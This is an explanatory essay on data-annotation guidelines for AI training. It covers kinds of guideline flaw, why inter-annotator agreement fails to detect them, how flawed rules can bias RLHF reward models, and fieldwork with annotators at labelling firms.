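# What annotators know about flawed labelling guidelines, and how that knowledge can reach researchers

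## How labelling guidelines are written, passed down and enforced

Data annotation is the work of adding labels, ratings or written answers to raw data so that it can be used to train or test an AI system. The people who do this work, called annotators, follow a guideline that sets out how to treat each item through written instructions, definitions and examples. The guideline comes from the requester, which is the researcher, laboratory or company that wants the labels. Its writers have usually looked at a sample of the data, while the annotators together go through all of it and may find faults in the guideline that the writers missed.

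It is reasonable to expect annotators to know about flaws in their guidelines. An annotator who has labelled two thousand comments has met odd cases that the guideline's writers didn't think of. But they may not know who wants the labels or what they are for, and so may not know which of these cases matter. Much depends on how a guideline passes from its writers to annotators, and on what the requester does with the labels afterwards.

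*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), a study based on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had worked on annotation projects, divides annotation into labelling, evaluation and production. In labelling, the annotator identifies or sorts something, for instance by drawing a box round each person in a photograph. In evaluation, the annotator judges something, for instance by scoring an essay or picking the better of two chatbot answers. In production, the annotator makes new data, such as a caption for a video. All three need rules for cases that are harder than they look, such as whether a face on a billboard counts as a person, or whether a short correct answer is better than a long correct one.

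### From a concept to a set of rules

A requester starts with a concept such as "offensive" or "helpful", defines it, and turns the definition into a guideline that annotators can apply item by item. Harvey and colleagues argue that this makes annotation a kind of measurement, with the guideline as part of the instrument.

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from the financial data company Bloomberg, gives a fair picture of who is involved at this point. It collects the advice of more than 30 experienced project managers and lists three key people for a new project: one who knows the product and its users, one who runs the annotation from day to day, and an engineer who will build the system. These three, who do not include annotators, explore the data, agree on a goal and draw up a first set of labels. The guide tells managers to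 set aside time for drafting the guideline and training people, and warns that a poor guideline leads to wasted effort and a lot of back-and-forth with the annotators.

Small choices in a guideline can change what the labels mean. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had worked on trial transcripts, marking passages that stereotyped women. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other constantly, so the team had to decide whether a broken-up exchange counted once or three times. It chose to label longer stretches of text because that made annotators more likely to agree. As a result, a repeated insinuation counted only once, although the researcher believed that repetition was part of what swayed listeners. The choice affected what the study measured, but an annotator who joined later would have seen it as a rule about how much text to select.

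Even the layout of a task affects how annotators label. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) describe an experiment with five designs of a single labelling task. Depending on the design, annotators marked 52% to 59% of items as offensive and 27% to 34% as hate speech.

### One guideline on its way down

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) documented most of the steps in making *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA that records which of two chatbot answers people judge better. They took prompts from real users, generated answers with 17 models and paired the answers. Their guideline asked annotators to score each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and offered a separate option for pairs in which neither answer was valid.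 Annotators also had to justify each score in a sentence or two. For computer code, in addition to the standard criteria, they had to consider whether the answer contained enough comments and followed accepted coding style. They could search the web but not ask a chatbot.

Two intermediaries, firms that stand between a requester and the annotators, managed these people for NVIDIA. Scale AI handled the English-language items, and Translated handled the other languages. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part.

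Intermediaries recruit and train annotators, and in doing so they settle some of what a guideline means. Wang and colleagues found that scores from Scale AI's annotators clustered near −2 and 2, while those from Translated's annotators were closer to the middle. They suggested that Scale AI might "explicitly or implicitly" train its annotators to judge more strongly, though easier prompts in the multilingual set could also explain the difference. The requester did not know what its own intermediary had taught the annotators.

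Annotators' questions also tend to go no further than the vendor. For an earlier dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Scale AI contracted the annotators, set their pay, and ran the support teams, the moderated discussion channels and an anonymous hotline for concerns. An annotator puzzled by a rule would presumably have asked Scale AI first, although it had not written the rule.

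That is still more support than many annotators get. According to Eckman and colleagues, common practice is to hand over a PDF of instructions, take no questions, start production at once and check quality after the data are in. They would prefer instructions to change as the work goes on, with annotators flagging ambiguous cases early, meaning those where the guideline does not contain enough to settle the label.

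### Checks, votes and rejected work

One common check is the gold task, an item whose answer the requester has fixed in advance, often with an expert's help. Requesters can use gold tasks as an entrance test or slip them in among ordinary items. Interviewees told Harvey and colleagues that a gold set which represents the concept badly will miss the same problems every time. Gold tasks also test annotators against the guideline author's reading of the guideline, so they won't expose a fault in that reading unless somebody asks why so many careful people fail the same item.

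When an item has no preset answer, requesters compare annotators with one another. Agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Raw agreement percentages are misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each mark 90% of comments as harmless, they will match on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing by one minus chance agreement. If those two annotators matched on 90% of comments, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

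High agreement does not establish validity, the extent to which labels capture the concept they are meant to measure. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can all interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same wrong way. The managers they interviewed knew this, but most still aimed for high agreement because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept the labels.

In the NVIDIA project, three to five people scored each pair independently, and the team merged their scores after the checks. It removed any pair that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it took the three scores closest to each other and averaged them, or dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If five annotators gave 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the team would discard the scores of the two who preferred the first answer. The average of the other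 three rounds to 2, so the dataset would record that the second answer is better.

The two annotators may have been careless, or they may have been the only ones who spotted an error. Wang and colleagues take large disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had overlooked something important. They do not mention that an unclear guideline would also produce large disagreement. Agreement in the final data is about 0.89, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. The team attributes this partly to strict recruitment and partly to the filtering.

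Other projects simply take a majority vote. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used three workers per item on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, at one cent per comparison. Under the instructions, workers had to balance helpfulness against suitable length according to a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071), which gives the two equal weight.

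Workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% to take part in that study, meaning earlier requesters had accepted nearly everything they submitted. On platforms of this kind, a requester can reject work and decline to pay for it, and each rejection lowers the approval rate that determines who gets the next job. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error and rejected large numbers of people. Widespread disagreement more probably comes from unclear instructions, or from items that lack the information needed to label them. Unclear instructions are a guideline flaw (a fault in the instructions, categories or rules), and refusing to pay annotators does not fix them.

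Big projects also have human reviewers who check the annotators' work, and these reviewers have their own guidelines. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained documents from OpenAI projects in which contractors review other contractors' work, partly to catch forbidden use of chatbots. Reviewers must not tell annotators why they suspect them, since that would make cheating easier to hide. The rule is sensible for policing, but it leaves innocent annotators with no way of knowing which habit looked suspicious.

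### How preferences become a reward

Records of which answer an annotator judged better are called preference data, and their main use is to train a reward model. This is a model that learns from the annotators' choices to give a score to any answer, including answers no annotator has seen. In the usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

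1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback then uses the reward model in place of the annotators. A chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When Wang and colleagues applied this method to Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

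A single instruction in a guideline can affect how well a model trained on the labels performs. The code annotators mentioned earlier had instructions to consider comments and style. A reward model trained only on their labels chose the right answer in just 54.8% of the coding problems in JudgeBench, little better than chance on a test in which only correctness counts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style instructions caused this, but they do not regard them as a mistake, because working programmers need readable code. Whether the instructions were good depended on how someone would later use the labels, which an annotator could not have learned from an individual item.

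### Rubrics and the professionals who write them

By about early 2025, people in the industry were worried that this kind of training was becoming less effective. It produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Software was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether a program runs. No comparable test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies therefore tried to create such tests, collectively paying billions of dollars to professionals who could write down what good work looks like.

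The result is usually a rubric, a checklist of criteria by which a person or a model grades an AI answer. A rubric for a letter ending a tenancy might give three points for stating the correct notice period and take one away for needless jargon. The total can serve as a test result or as the reward in training. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the chief executive of Mercor, one of the firms that recruit these professionals, compared the work to an English professor writing a marking scheme for an essay or a poem.

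Dzieza found that the work behind these checklists is split into many jobs. Some people write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, and others use them to mark chatbot answers or write the ideal answer, known as a "golden output". A lawyer who writes a rubric is therefore both author and annotator, because she follows instructions from a firm like Mercor while setting rules for a stranger later in the process. She might see the flaws in the instructions she received but miss those in her own rubric.

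The instructions also keep changing. As people in the industry described it to Dzieza, a laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays an intermediary to find chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, then work pauses while the laboratory tests it. The laboratory may then ask for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task slower, the intermediary's price no longer covers the work, so the intermediary cuts pay or pushes people to work faster.

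### Who does the work

Bloomberg's guide distinguishes three workforces. Crowd workers are the cheapest and quickest to start. They suit simple tasks, are trained through written text on a platform, and are hard to supervise individually. Outsourcing firms, which the guide calls vendors, take longer to bring in but can handle private data and harder work under closer supervision. Full-time employees get the most sensitive or specialised material.

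Professionals on short contracts have since become a large group of their own. They get work through platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and Micro1, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes as labour middlemen for the big AI companies. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. According to an internal document that Cox obtained later that month, some OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand contractors.

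Pay varies widely. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms were recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more in November 2026. A Mercor project in which around 5,000 workers tagged Instagram videos for Meta ended in late 2025, then reappeared as the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. Advertised rates can also mislead. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that promised mathematicians $50 an hour, but half the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's questions at $25, and a question that the model answered too quickly earned nothing.

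AI models now do some of the labelling. The rules on using them differ from project to project, and many intermediaries forbid their annotators to do so.

Expert annotators may be no better briefed than crowd workers. The experts Dzieza interviewed knew the laboratory behind their project only as "the client", and complained that inexperienced managers gave contradictory instructions. One expert, a television producer, said he asked for guidance in the project's chat channel and got back a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment". He added that anyone whose judgment turned out to be wrong could lose the job.

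## Kinds of guideline flaw, and which ones an annotator can see

An annotator who asks a question and is told "Use your judgment" still has to enter a label. Whether good judgment helps depends on what is wrong with the guideline. Some flaws are obvious from a single item, but others are visible only to someone who compares many labels or knows what the data is for.

### What counts as clothing

A job labelling clothes in social media photos had most of these problems. In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) describes taking the unpaid training course for it on Remotasks, a platform Scale AI uses to find annotators. The main instruction was to label real items that real people can wear. Dresses on mannequins counted, but a cartoon shoe with eyeballs did not. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a short summary of the article, also lists a toy doll's clothes among the items that did not count.

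The test then showed Dzieza a picture of a magazine with photos of women in dresses. He decided the dresses didn't count because nobody can wear a photograph, but they did. The next picture showed a woman taking a selfie in front of a mirror, and her reflected blouse and shorts also counted. By the time he reached the paid work, the instructions ran to 43 printed pages. He had to label leggings but not tights, shoes but not flippers, and costumes but not armour, and he could never label towels, even if someone was wearing one.

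Dzieza explains the reason for the rule about reflections, which looks like a mistake to an annotator. An image model has only pixels to go on, and a shirt in a mirror has much the same pixels as a shirt. If annotators label one and skip the other, the model gets contradictory examples and won't work. An engineer who sees this problem in the first batch of labels sends the vendor another rule. That rule is right for a system that has to find shirts in pictures, but it would be wrong for one that counts how many garments a person owns, because the clothes in every mirror selfie would be counted twice. An annotator who complains that reflections aren't clothes has misunderstood the job in the first case and found a flaw in the second, but can't tell from the photo which case applies, because it is the same in both.

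Excluding armour is a different sort of problem. People can wear armour and flippers, so these exclusions contradict the instruction at the top of the manual. The manual's pictures of things to label included someone in the helmet of Kylo Ren, a Star Wars villain, which is part of a costume and looks much like armour. An annotator who gets a photo of a man in a plastic breastplate at a party can see that one rule requires a label and another forbids it, even if she knows nothing about the purpose of the data.

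### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems by their source, on the grounds that the source determines the remedy. They list five:

- **Error:** the annotator did not follow the instructions. Their interviewees mostly blamed tiredness, or shortcuts such as judging the mood of a text by its keywords.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions do not contain enough information to settle the label.
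- **Impossibility:** the data does not contain enough information to settle the label.
- **Subjectivity:** the label depends on the annotator's own values, beliefs or assumptions.
- **Identity:** the label comes from the wrong kind of annotator, as when a chatbot fills in a survey of human preferences.

Ambiguity and impossibility are easy to confuse. Suppose annotators must mark every adult in a set of photos. If the guideline doesn't define "adult", a person who is plainly about seventeen is an ambiguous case, and a better definition will settle it. If the person is in deep shadow, the case is impossible to label, because no definition will help. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark items as impossible to label, which separates these cases from ambiguous ones. A guideline without that option is itself flawed, because annotators have to guess and their guesses are stored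 as data.

One suggested way to separate ambiguity from subjectivity is to ask the same annotator to label the same item again later. Someone with a firm opinion should give the same label, while someone guessing at a vague instruction may not. Researchers hardly ever do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a retest. The method can also miss ambiguity, because an annotator who handles an ambiguous case by inventing a private rule (for example, that armour with a cape is a costume) will apply that rule again next week and look like someone with a firm opinion.

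Real cases mix these sources of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, points out that an ambiguous phrase can split annotators by the groups they belong to. The disagreement then looks like a clash of values, although the fault is in the text.

Three more flaws are worth separating because annotators encounter them differently. Rules can contradict each other, as with the armour. A category can be missing, so that the annotator understands the item but has no label for it. And a category can be clear, complete and easy to apply but fail to measure the intended concept. Harvey and colleagues cite an example of this last flaw, in which annotators recorded people's moment-to-moment emotional states in videos of their faces. The practitioners in charge then judged the labels by whether a model could use them to predict a broad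 outcome, such as whether the person was generally sad. An annotator could follow every instruction about fleeting expressions without learning that the practitioners were checking for something else.

### Eighteen errors in driving data

The most detailed list of such problems in one industry comes from Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. They interviewed 20 people at six companies and four research institutes about the labelled camera, radar and laser-scanner data used in automated driving. About 50 hours of recorded interviews yielded 18 recurring types of error: six of completeness, five of accuracy and seven of consistency.

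The paper calls all 18 problems "annotation errors", but relatively few are mistakes by annotators. Wrong class labels and badly drawn boxes often are, but ambiguous instructions, insufficient guidance, missing feedback loops and requirements lost between firms are faults of the guideline or of the organisations around it.

One interviewee, a perception expert at a firm that supplies annotations, said that the firm often revises its clients' guidelines, and that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand one. That is more than three times the length of the clothing manual. Excessive length is itself a flaw. The rule an annotator needs may well be in the guideline, but she has to know it exists and find it in limited time. If she misses it, the requester records an error, even though the guideline is at least half responsible.

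Another guideline required labels for "relevant" pedestrians without defining the word, and annotators interpreted it differently. They disagreed, for instance, about a pedestrian on a scooter. Relevance presumably has to do with what the car should do next, which is hard to judge from the image alone.

A third project took its list of categories from the United States, and the list did not include trams. Any annotator labelling a European street would notice this the first time a tram appeared. But if the software requires a label, she will probably choose "bus" or "train". The finished dataset then has trams labelled as other vehicles, and nobody will notice unless they look for trams.

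Annotators can't see some flaws in a guideline unless they know what the data is for. One interviewee warned against underestimating the size of objects, because boxes that are too small cause trouble in collision avoidance. An annotator told only to be accurate would consider a box that is slightly too tight as bad as one that is slightly too loose, and wouldn't know which mistake to avoid without knowing that a car will steer by the box. Saeeda and colleagues list lack of purpose knowledge among their 18 errors, and a machine learning expert told them that annotators often say they could do better work if they knew what the data was supposed to train.

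That remark is second-hand, as is most of the study's evidence about annotators. The interviewees were largely engineers, researchers and quality specialists, so the list records what people further up the chain believe goes wrong. Saeeda and colleagues also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, which is sensible for finding common errors but would discard a rare flaw that one attentive person had spotted.

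A follow-up, *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025), matches the 18 errors to causes and remedies. For attributes that are missing because the guideline has gaps, it proposes a card on which the parties define in advance what is in and out of scope. That should help with gaps people can foresee, but a testing expert told Saeeda and colleagues that nobody can write explicit guidelines for scenarios nobody knows about. People have to find those scenarios by looking at the data.

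### Where each kind becomes visible

The table puts the five sources and the three extra flaws together.

| Kind of problem | Example | Where it becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Error (the annotator's mistake, not a guideline flaw) | Skipping a shoe that the rules clearly cover | Across many items, or when somebody checks the work |
| Ambiguity | A reflected shirt, before there was a rule about reflections | On one item, if the annotator thinks of both readings; otherwise only when somebody compares annotators |
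| Impossibility | The age of a person in deep shadow | On one item |
| Contradictory rules | Label whatever people can wear; do not label armour | On one item that falls under both rules |
| Missing category | A tram, when the list has only cars, buses and lorries | On one item, though the evidence disappears once annotators use the nearest label |
| Subjectivity | Whether a joke is hateful | Across many annotators, since each may find the answer obvious |
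| Identity | A chatbot's answers in a survey of human preferences | Only to someone who knows whose judgment the requester wanted |
| Category that does not measure the concept | Momentary expressions used to judge general sadness | Only to someone who knows the purpose |

The right-hand column gives what an attentive annotator could notice in principle. Fieldwork suggests that many annotators take the categories they receive for granted.

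Annotators see more items than guideline writers do, so they are the better people to ask about rare flaws that are visible on a single item. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a careful version of normal practice, in which a team tries out its guideline on about 50 items, answers questions and fills in missing rules before labelling starts. If a problem affects one item in ten, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly contain it. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is about 40%, and for one in a thousand it is 5%. An annotator who goes on to label 2,000 items has an 86% chance of meeting the one-in-a-thousand problem at least once.

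### Why agreement misses flaws

Requesters usually look for trouble by measuring agreement, and it is a poor detector of guideline flaws. Suppose a guideline works perfectly on 90% of items and has no rule for the other 10%, where annotators split evenly between two labels. Any two annotators will agree on all of the first group and on half of the second:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

A tenth of the labels are coin tosses, but agreement is still 95%, which would delight most requesters. Cohen's kappa is also excellent, at 0.90, if the two labels are equally common overall. The coin tosses are unlikely to be spread randomly across the data. If they happen to be all the pedestrians on scooters, a model trained on the data will learn nothing dependable about pedestrians on scooters.

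Agreement also rises to 100% if all annotators misread the guideline in the same way, or if its author fills the gap with a bad rule and they all follow it. A requester who looks only at agreement will conclude that the guideline has improved.

Patterns of disagreement can mislead as well. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* had five people label each item after the pilot, and all five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases. The paper treats this as evidence that the remaining disagreements were not due to unclear guidelines, which would have produced much more random divergence. That inference is weak because an unclear rule usually leaves only two plausible labels, perhaps three, and five annotators choosing among so few can't all give different ones. The pilot was a good idea, but this statistic can't show whether it worked.

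Asking annotators why they disagreed is more informative than calculating agreement statistics. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators classified the reasons for their own disagreements. Their initial answers were identical on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. In many of the disagreements, both labels were correct at once. Counting those as agreement and correcting plain mistakes raised the figure to at least 72% for every question. The annotators called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that they had understood the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. Agreement statistics could not have separated these kinds of disagreement, because they count each one as the same mismatch.

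In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two preference datasets whose makers had previously released only combined scores. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the items with high disagreement, so its users could not have seen how much the annotators disagreed.

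Zhang and colleagues then read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. The length of the answers contributed to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. In one of these, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One answer described such a server, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into. Mistakes in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of disputes.

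They conclude from this that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not annotator error. That seems right, but the guideline could still be flawed. Disputes over length reveal a gap in the instructions if the requester has a firm view on length and could have written a rule about it, but they are the data the requester needs if the aim is to learn what people like.

Either way, the usual training method discards the information. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly in disputed pairs as in pairs on which annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual judgment instead of the majority's choice.

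### Why a flaw does more harm than noise

For a reward model, it matters a great deal whether the bad labels from a flawed guideline fall on both sides or all push in one direction, because more data can average out only the first kind. Treating all guideline flaws as noise hides this difference. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), for instance, groups unclear guidelines with inattention and mistakes, and contrasts them all with differences of belief, which it calls signal. It does recommend clarifying the task when the guideline is at fault.

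Suppose answer B is slightly better than answer A, so that the gap between their scores, r_A − r_B, is −0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators will then choose A 38% of the time. If careless clicking flips 20% of the labels at random, A's share rises to 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.62, or 43%, so most labels still favour B. As long as random flips affect fewer than half the labels, they shrink the gap between the answers without changing their order.

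Now suppose annotators make no mistakes but follow a rule that rewards something A happens to have, such as section headings. If the rule adds 1 to A's score, the difference becomes +0.5, annotators choose A 62% of the time, and the reward model learns that the worse answer is better.

| Situation | A's share of single judgments | Chance that A wins a majority of three | Difference the reward model learns |
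|---|---|---|---|
| Sound guideline, no mistakes | 38% | 32% | −0.5 |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 43% | 39% | −0.3 |
| Rule adds 1 to A, no mistakes | 62% | 68% | +0.5 |

The third column shows the effect of majority voting, the standard remedy. A vote among independent annotators reduces the effect of random flips but strengthens the effect of the rule, so hiring more annotators makes the wrong answer more certain. If half of them quietly ignore the rule, the two answers get equal numbers of votes, and a requester who then removes that half as "unreliable" for failing to follow instructions restores the full error.

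*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about a different cause, shifts in judgment among annotators who share working conditions. It adds that a reward model is likely to learn the shift as a general rule. If the skewed labels favour certain wording, the model may reward that wording wherever it occurs, and further training can then make it more common in a chatbot's answers. This may have happened with NVIDIA's code data, where annotators were told to consider comments and style, and a reward model then did little better than chance at picking correct code.

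Experiments support the claim that reward models tolerate random mistakes, up to a point. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random in a public preference dataset and measured the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one. Even pure noise can bias a reward model. When half the labels were wrong, so that the data contained no information about preferences, the correlation between scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

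In the tests in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the ratings made almost no difference to a reward model's benchmark results, while random corruption gradually lowered them. This seems to contradict the argument about flaws, but the shift was a calibration error, the sort that arises when annotators use a rating scale too generously or too harshly. A rule that rewards headings favours a particular kind of answer, which such a shift need not do, so the experiment doesn't show that rules like that are harmless.

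An annotator would struggle to notice the flaw in the headings rule from the task alone. Each of her labels is correct under the guideline, and the two answers are close enough in quality that choosing A never looks absurd. To object, she would need to know that the requester cares about substance and would be unhappy with a chatbot that puts headings on everything.

### When disagreement with a rule is evidence of a flaw

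An annotator who thinks a rule is wrong may have found a flaw, or may simply disagree with the requester. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) makes a distinction that helps tell these apart. In descriptive annotation, the requester wants annotators' own views, while in prescriptive annotation, the requester wants them to apply the one view set out in the guideline. Any disagreement in prescriptive annotation calls for action, because either someone has misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate. In descriptive annotation, disagreement may be what the requester hoped to learn about, but real differences of opinion are hard to distinguish from carelessness.

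They tested the difference on 60 annotators in three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Pairs of annotators in this group agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20 (using a version for more than two annotators). The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using a detailed guideline, and reached 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. Their agreement was 73% and their kappa 0.15, no better than the first group's.

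The third group matters because a requester who supplies a paragraph of definition may think she has issued a guideline when in practice she is collecting annotators' opinions. The second group's result shows only that people can learn to apply detailed rules consistently, which they could also do with bad rules. Röttger and colleagues see another benefit in writing the rules down, because people can then examine and challenge the belief behind them.

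Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that how much weight such a challenge should carry depends on why the requester is asking annotators, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

On the extension model, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If designers think an annotator has judged an answer wrongly, they have no reason to defer to her. But she can still be right that a guideline is flawed, because designers can write a rule that fails to produce the results they intended. An annotator who points out that the headings rule keeps favouring worse answers is helping them get the answers they want.

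On the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't. If a nurse says that a guideline's example contains a dangerous dose, the designers have a reason to check it, whatever they believed before. Annotators can also provide evidence of what a community thinks. One person's objection to a rule about offensive language is weak evidence of that, but if a third of a representative group objects, the rule probably misstates the community's standard.

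Under the authority model, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public, so their disagreement with a rule is closer to a vote than to evidence. Coyne recommends this model for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance at all. He thinks only a random or representative group has this authority, not a lone annotator, and only if the designers have agreed to be bound by the group's decision.

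The three models also call for different checks. Gold tasks with the designers' answers suit the extension model. If the requester wants to learn what the public thinks, neither those tasks nor a demand for high agreement makes sense. Coyne finds that people running real projects mix the models without noticing. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, the standards of their community or their own. Coyne thinks that many instructions have this problem and that it may partly explain why agreement is often low. He also thinks annotators may be unable to put the dilemma into words. This is a philosophical diagnosis that he has not tested. If he is right, an annotator could run into the flaw on every item and have nothing specific to report.

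His remedy is to have annotators judge factual accuracy, offensiveness and style as separate tasks, each with its own instructions. This would also make complaints easier to interpret, because disputes about facts would no longer be mixed up with disputes about tone.

### Answers made up on the spot

All of this assumes that annotators have judgments worth consulting, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, using whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of human ratings. On three occasions, one annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a friendly greeting, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's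 safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

These are extreme cases, but inconsistency was common. In the first dataset, when one person rated two near-identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time. In the second, 17% of ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from the second dataset, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

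The last figure shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not which set of verdicts is better. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of that gap could come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models. Their evidence on equivalent wording also rests on only three pairs of prompts.

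This argument against trusting annotators about guidelines is a strong reason not to treat a bare preference, or a vague sense that a rule is wrong, as evidence of anything. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a report that two rules conflict or that there is no category for trams, because anyone can check such a report against the guideline and the item, whether or not the annotator held a settled view beforehand.

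The "Hello" ratings may point to a flaw in the task, because a routine greeting has no sensible place on a 100-point scale, and people who must give a number will give one. The annotator who gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 probably did not remember the earlier ones, so whoever had all three scores was best placed to notice the problem.

Consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a guideline, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can label consistently for months and pass every retest. Their disagreements will look like a difference in taste, although the two annotators are answering different questions. One way to discover this is to ask annotators what they think the word means.

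## What fieldwork shows annotators notice and leave unquestioned

Several researchers have asked annotators questions like these at work. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation firms, one in Buenos Aires in June 2019 and the other in Sofia, Bulgaria, a month later. Both firms hired people who had trouble finding other work. The Buenos Aires firm had about 200 workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, who earned the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia firm had three salaried employees and paid about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, by the picture. The researchers observed the work and conducted 24 interviews, about ten with annotators and the rest with managers and engineers, some of them at other companies.

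### Damaged cars, a petrol station and faces

A Spanish client had sent the Sofia firm photographs of damaged cars. Annotators chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. The founder, whom the study calls Eva, thought the client was building an app for insurers or car-hire companies. Ali, an annotator who ran the project day to day and answered the others' questions, did not know what the client was building. He hadn't asked, because clients' instructions normally contained everything the team needed.

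Without knowing the app's purpose, annotators could not judge whether the severity scale was any good. A long scratch is expensive to repaint but doesn't make a car unsafe, so it is severe if the app estimates repair bills but not if it decides which cars can go back on the road. The team could only check that everyone applied the client's document the same way. If the annotators' labels were visibly inconsistent, Ali called them into the office and worked with them for a few hours.

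In Buenos Aires, annotators wrote the categories themselves, which requesters normally do. A large company choosing between several annotation firms asked each of them, as a trial, to count and classify the vehicles driving into a petrol station. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started with the first hour of video. Some of them lost count within minutes, so the team leader suggested agreeing on categories first and giving each annotator one to count. They quickly settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they went along. This raised the questions of whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

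These are the questions a guideline's author should ask, and the team raised them while working through a single video. But they were not comfortable doing it. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said they were "not really used to this kind of ambiguity", and Nati, the quality analyst, said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. Elisabeth also recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client told the team it was all wrong. She concluded that she had been wrong all along, but the instructions may have allowed both interpretations.

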